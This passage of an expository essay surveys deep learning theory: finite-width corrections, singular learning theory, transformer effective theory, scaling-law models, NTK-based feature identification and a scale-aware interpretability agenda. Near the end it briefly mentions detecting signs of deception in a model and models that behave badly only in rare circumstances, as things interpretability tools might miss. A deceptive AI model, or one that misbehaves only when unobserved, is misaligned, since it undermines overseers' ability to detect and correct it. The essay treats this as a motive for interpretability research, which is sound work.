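| Learning mechanics | Any solvable case, limit or empirical law | Averages such as test loss | The meaning of individual features |

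Mean-field theory can have small corrections too, even though the book's expansion fails under μP. In *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) start from an infinitely wide network that already learns features, then add corrections in powers of 1/n. In the infinite-width limit, each neuron's behaviour depends on the kernels, which are averages over the neurons, so one has to solve for both together. The features' movement doesn't have to be small, because the limit already includes it.

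Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the leading corrections generally make narrower networks worse, and that stronger feature learning brings a network closer to its infinite-width limit. In the book, by contrast, feature learning grows with distance from the limit. But the leading correction describes the error well only for simple tasks. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, finite width changed the speed of training even after they averaged over many networks. Higher-order corrections seem to matter on realistic tasks, so starting from a better limit doesn't guarantee that one correction is enough. Ringel and colleagues also warn that solving a theory's equations numerically may take more work than training the network.

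Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, does not expand in width at all. It asks which regions of weights a Bayesian learner prefers as the number of examples T grows. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains the answer in terms of a free energy, which is approximately

F = T × loss + λ log T.

The learner favors the region with the lowest F. The learning coefficient λ measures a region's complexity. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the region's best is proportional to ε^λ. With a single weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2, and the flatter w⁴ gives λ = 1/4. Suppose a simple solution's λ is 5 lower than a complex one's, and its loss per example is 0.01 higher. The learner then favors the simple solution until it has seen about 4,200 examples, when it switches to the complex one.

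This gives a reason why a very large model need not overfit, since λ can be far smaller than its parameter count would suggest. Hoogland admits that the theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner and that only experiments can show whether its predictions carry over to SGD. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about a further limit. One argued that the formula applies only when there are many examples relative to the size of the model, while people want to explain the opposite case. Another replied that such approximations often work at ordinary sample sizes.

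Learning mechanics brings together several approaches rather than competing with them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a future theory that would predict measurable averages of training from first principles. Simon, Kunin and colleagues see parts of this theory in solvable models, infinite limits and empirical scaling laws, and they regard singular learning theory as pursuing the same goal with other tools. They cite the book among studies of finite-size corrections, but conclude that the NTK limit is probably "not the right one to study" because features stay fixed in it. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a unified account of nonlinear networks that learn features.

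### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for a belief behind much of this research, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. When physicists simulate a fluid on a grid of points, a finer grid takes more computation and gives a smaller error, and width and depth might work the same way. If so, finite size typically hurts performance, and engineers accept this to save data, memory and computing time. Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis would be falsified if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

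Under μP, networks can learn features even at infinite width. The book's networks learn features at fixed depth only because their width is finite, but this does not refute the hypothesis, since finite width is not the only way to get feature learning.

The hypothesis can also hold within the book's own scaling if depth grows in proportion to width. Simon and colleagues include limits in which two sizes grow at a fixed ratio among those worth studying. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons then approximates an infinite network with the same depth-to-width ratio, L/n = 0.01, and that ratio is a design choice, not an error. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a theorist who finds a helpful finite-size effect can always look for a different limit that includes it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

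Comparisons across widths mostly support the hypothesis, as long as wider networks keep learning features. Bordelon and Pehlevan cite several experiments in which wider networks do better under mean-field scaling. Results under NTK scaling are mixed, since extra width reduces both random variation and feature learning. *Adaptive kernel predictors* compares networks of several widths, trained with noisy gradient descent, against infinite-width predictions. Under μP, the networks stayed close to the prediction at every width, and finite width added little test loss. Under NTK scaling, the frozen-feature prediction did not hold consistently across widths.

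*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds the same contrast in networks without activation functions. Feature learning weakens as width grows under NTK scaling but not under mean-field scaling, where limited width mainly adds random variation that slows training. These results cover changes in width alone. Comparing networks at fixed L/n, where depth grows in proportion to width, would test the book's theory more directly.

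## What other researchers have built on the theory

Physicists have extended the book's calculations to transformers and to finer statistical details, mostly for untrained networks. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the neural tangent kernel and the idea of an effective theory, and they apply both far outside the conditions in which the book's results hold.

### Transformers at initialization

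In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) calculated, block by block, the size of a transformer's forward signals and backward gradients. From this they derived how the initial weights and learning rate of each group of parameters should scale with the width n, mainly under the NTK parametrization. They left out the corrections for finite width, which they said would have quadrupled the length of the paper, so they used the book's method of choosing scales but not its expansion in L/n.

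Unlike the book, the paper includes experiments on trained models. Dinan and colleagues compared NTK scaling with the standard practice of using one learning rate for all parameters.

| Model | Task | Parameters | What they tuned | Result of NTK scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Classifying photographs | 86 million | Learning rate and weight decay | More accurate, with fewer sudden spikes in training |
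| BART-large | Restoring corrupted text | 405 million | Learning rate | Marginally worse, but less sensitive to a low learning rate |
| R2C2 | Restoring corrupted text | 2.7 billion | Nothing | Faster at first; they stopped after 15,000 of 200,000 steps |

Dinan and colleagues credit the gain on photographs to a higher learning rate for the positional embeddings, the numbers that encode where each patch of the image sits. The theory sets this rate 768 times higher than that of the main weights. For the main weight matrices, the best NTK setting works out at a learning rate of 20/768^1.5, or about 0.0009, which is almost the same as the best standard rate of 0.001. The result is useful to engineers, but it reveals little about the book's account of feature learning. Dinan and colleagues also trained each model at only one width, so they didn't test whether good settings carry over from small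 models to large ones.

They tried two more scalings from Yaida's family on the photographs. The one halfway between NTK and μP did best, and μP did worst. This slightly supports Roberts's side of the dispute over parametrization, although it is only one model on one task.

### Diagrams for finite width

Other physicists took up the finite-width corrections. Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023) calculated them in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* using Feynman diagrams, which particle physicists use to track the terms in a perturbative expansion. Each interaction in a diagram contributes a factor of 1/n, so the diagram shows how small its term is. The group, which included Zhengkang Zhang, recovered the book's result for correlations among four signals and added new ones for six and eight.

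To reach criticality, the book tunes two numbers, the variances of the weights and of the biases, so that the average signal stays steady. But an engineer trains a single network, and the higher correlations describe how far it can stray from the average. Banta and colleagues also show that one condition is enough to control every correlation, even though this seems to require many more conditions than there are numbers to tune.

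*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* extends the technique from signals to the NTK. For ReLU, it proves that the average of H(x, x), which measures how a training step on an input changes the output for that same input, needs no finite-width correction. For general pairs of inputs, the first correction matches simulated networks down to a width of about 20, which is surprisingly narrow for an expansion around infinite width. Both papers strengthen the book's treatment of the statistics of untrained networks, which was already the easiest part to check.

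### A solvable model of scaling laws

Roberts himself next brought the data into the theory. The test error of language models falls as a power of the number of parameters and of the amount of training data, a pattern engineers call a scaling law. In 2022 Roberts, Alexander Maloney and James Sully proposed a model of this pattern that is simple enough to solve.

In their model, each input is a mixture of M hidden directions, and the k-th direction has a variance proportional to k^−(1+α). A few directions account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of ever weaker ones. The learner sees T examples and fits a weighted sum of N random features. If data is plentiful, it can capture roughly the N strongest directions, and its error comes from the rest:

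error ∝ Σₖ₍ₖ>N₎ k^−(1+α) ≈ N^−α / α.

The power law in the error therefore comes from the power law in the data. With α = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many features. If data is the scarcer resource, the error depends on T instead of N. Increasing both in proportion works best, because increasing only one makes the error level off at a value set by the other. The error also stops following a power law where the data does, since adding features beyond M does not reduce it further.

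Nonlinear activation functions keep this from happening sooner. A linear model could use only 1,000 directions in an image of 1,000 pixels, but nonlinear features add more directions that continue the same power law. Zhang later solved the model more generally with field-theory diagrams and explained why N and T play symmetrical roles in it.

This model can explain only so much because its features are random and stay fixed, as in an infinitely wide network under NTK scaling. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe a later solvable model whose creators tested this limitation experimentally. They found that networks with fixed features followed scaling laws, but networks that learned features made better use of the same amount of computation.

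### The book's features as units to interpret

In the 2022 post that started the dispute over parametrization, jylin04 made two proposals for interpretability. One was about what to look at. Researchers had mostly studied individual neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The post suggested the book's "effective features" instead. There is one for each weight θᵢ, and to a first approximation it is

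∂f/∂θᵢ + Σⱼ (change in θⱼ during training) × ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ,

with both derivatives taken at initialization. The first term is the fixed random feature of an infinitely wide network, and the second is what training adds to it.

The other proposal was that, if a trained network is like a program, researchers could first work out the "programming language" that its architecture and learning algorithm use, and only then read the program that a given dataset produces. Most interpretability researchers start with the program. The book is a rare attempt to work out the language, since its theory covers a whole class of networks regardless of dataset.

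The main difficulty, which the post acknowledged, is that there are as many effective features as weights. A perceptron of GPT-3's shape would have about 12,000 of them for every neuron. The post suggested starting with a toy model or finding a clever combination of features. It also raised the question of how the idea fits with circuits, in which a network builds complex features out of simple ones, since the book's formula treats all effective features alike.

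Nobody seems to have published a direct test of effective features. The closest attempt is by Jennifer Lin, who wrote the post as jylin04. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), Lin looked for features in the kernel of the trained network. The book gives some reason to look there. Greenspan and colleagues summarise its corrected formula for a trained network as close to regression with the average of the kernels before and after training.

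The kernel also avoids the problem of having so many weights, because it sums over all of them. For D inputs, it is a D × D table with at most D eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern that assigns a number to every input, and its eigenvalue λ determines how quickly the network learns the pattern. With a fixed kernel, each training step multiplies the error along that pattern by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Lin conjectures that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues match features that people can understand.

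Lin first tried modular addition with P = 29, where the right answer is known. In a perceptron with 512 neurons, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 patterns and again after the next 56. The first group matched waves in the two input numbers, with a score of 27.5 out of 28 for one of them. The second group scored 26.5 for waves in their sum, compared with about 1.8 for random patterns. The first match is less impressive because it exists before training, as a result of how the network reads its inputs and the symmetry of the addition table. The second match grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to grok.

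A small transformer gave stronger evidence. It uses only a few wave frequencies, which vary with the random seed, so the architecture and data alone can't determine them. The leading patterns in its last layer still matched the right waves almost perfectly, at 3.97 out of 4. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result for a ReLU perceptron trained on addition modulo 97. The perceptron's leading eigenvectors became waves and kept sharpening long after the network had fitted its training examples.

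Lin then used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, and 1,024 short passages from children's stories to test whether a pattern could pick out the passages where the next word was, for example, a noun or a past-tense verb. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best kernel pattern scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.838 for adverbs. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a network's activations vary most, scored 0.964 and 0.789. The kernel scored higher on 13 of 14 grammatical features, usually by a few hundredths.

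These results are promising, but they are correlations, and Lin has not shown that changing a pattern would change what the model does. The comparison also leaves out sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that represents each of a network's activations as a combination of a few directions, because Lin thought the dataset too small to train one. The book's theory doesn't predict these results, because the networks are far from the regime where its formulas hold. Lin calls the idea a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture".

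If the conjecture is correct, it would connect two meanings of the word "feature". *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers use the word for parts of a network that match human concepts, usually without defining it exactly. Theorists define feature learning as change in the NTK, a definition that is exact but "offers limited interpretability".

### Renormalization

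Greenspan and Vaintrob, who later criticized the book's expansion, used the book as a starting point in 2025. They were interested in renormalization, which physicists use to remove irrelevant detail systematically. Each step averages over the finest details, then adjusts what remains so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale predictions. The book describes each layer of a network as acting in a similar way on the distribution of signals passing through it. Greenspan and Vaintrob hoped that a version of this procedure could reduce a trained network to the features that matter.

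Even then, they suspected that the NTK was too weak a starting point because its features are frozen. They knew of one experiment in which renormalization clearly improved on the kernel's predictions, but it used MNIST, which doesn't require much feature learning. They also couldn't say how a network's width, its depth and the natural scale of its data are related. More broadly, they hoped for a theory that works at finite width without starting from the infinite limit.

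A reader who works in field theory asked what would serve as the cutoff, the rule for which details to discard. Physicists can often base it on distance or energy. Another reader doubted that anything inside a network could show which details matter.

The "scale-aware interpretability" agenda, which Greenspan and colleagues published in February 2026, leaves part of that choice to the researcher, who picks an observable, such as task performance or a sign of deception, and an acceptable error ε. The goal is then to guarantee that changing only the discarded features cannot move the observable by more than ε. Current tools don't provide this guarantee; a sparse autoencoder, for example, can reconstruct a network's activations well and still miss something dangerous.

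The cutoff could be based on the kernel's eigenvalues. If the learning rate times a pattern's eigenvalue is 0.1, the error along that pattern nearly disappears after 100 training steps (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003). If the product is 0.0001, 99 percent of the error remains. One can therefore drop the patterns with small eigenvalues and lose little of what a fixed-kernel network has learned so far.

This works best when the eigenvalues drop sharply, as they do after Lin's groups of 56. The scaling-law model has no such drop, so there is no natural place to stop. With α = 0.5, the first 1,000 directions leave out about 2.4 percent of the variance, and the first 4,000 still leave out about 1.2 percent. The directions left out may also account for much of the improvement in better models. *Spectral Reach* (2026) found that training a small language model shifted weight towards smaller eigenvalues of its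 kernel, though the effect was moderate and the calculation covered a single text sample.

Greenspan and colleagues warn of features that seem to fade as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. This may be the most important case for safety, since a model might behave badly only in rare circumstances.

So far the agenda is only a plan for a toy model of renormalization in neural networks and, later, a general tool for real ones. The paper has no experiments of its own but cites related results, including Lin's. It acknowledges that the right scales are unknown, that the tool may require too much compute to run on the largest models, and that guarantees proved in simple cases may weaken in realistic ones.

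### Roberts on understanding whole systems

In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, recorded shortly before he joined OpenAI, Roberts said his contrarian view was that "we can really understand these systems". He compared a network's weights to the molecules of a gas, and its visible behaviour, such as writing a poem or solving a maths problem, to temperature and pressure. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the statistics of molecules and calculate where the simplest law goes wrong. Large systems often become simple because random differences average out. Roberts added that "of course" this is not exactly what happens in large language models, but he expects the same methods to apply.

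The comparison with a gas is weakest when it comes to data. Averaging over gas molecules loses nothing because they are interchangeable, but averaging over a trained network's weights can lose what the network has learned. The book's results about initialization depend on width, depth and activation function, and are the same whether the network is about to learn chess or French. Results that ignore the training data can't explain structure that comes from the data, and that structure is most of what interpretability researchers want to find.

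One answer is jylin04's distinction between the language and the program. A theory that ignores the data could still narrow the search by showing which kinds of program an architecture tends to learn. But finding out whether a particular model is deceptive also requires reading the program.

The criticism that the book ignores data is also only partly true. Its formula for a trained network contains every training input and correct answer, and a kernel can pick up structure from them even before training, as Lin's first 56 patterns show. But the formula treats the dataset as a list and doesn't identify which regularities matter, so someone still has to work out what the resulting function has picked up from the data.

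The scaling-law model goes further by describing the data statistically. In the interview, Roberts suggested that scaling laws may come from the data more than from any special architecture. But the model describes a dataset mainly by a single exponent, α, which is enough to predict how fast the average error falls but not that a network will learn about nouns.

Greenspan and colleagues want to study the structure of data in its own right. They propose to train networks on artificial datasets with a known hierarchy of features and check whether an interpretability tool recovers that hierarchy. Aryeh Brill, one of the group, has published code that generates such datasets. The renormalization tool they would like to test on them does not exist yet.
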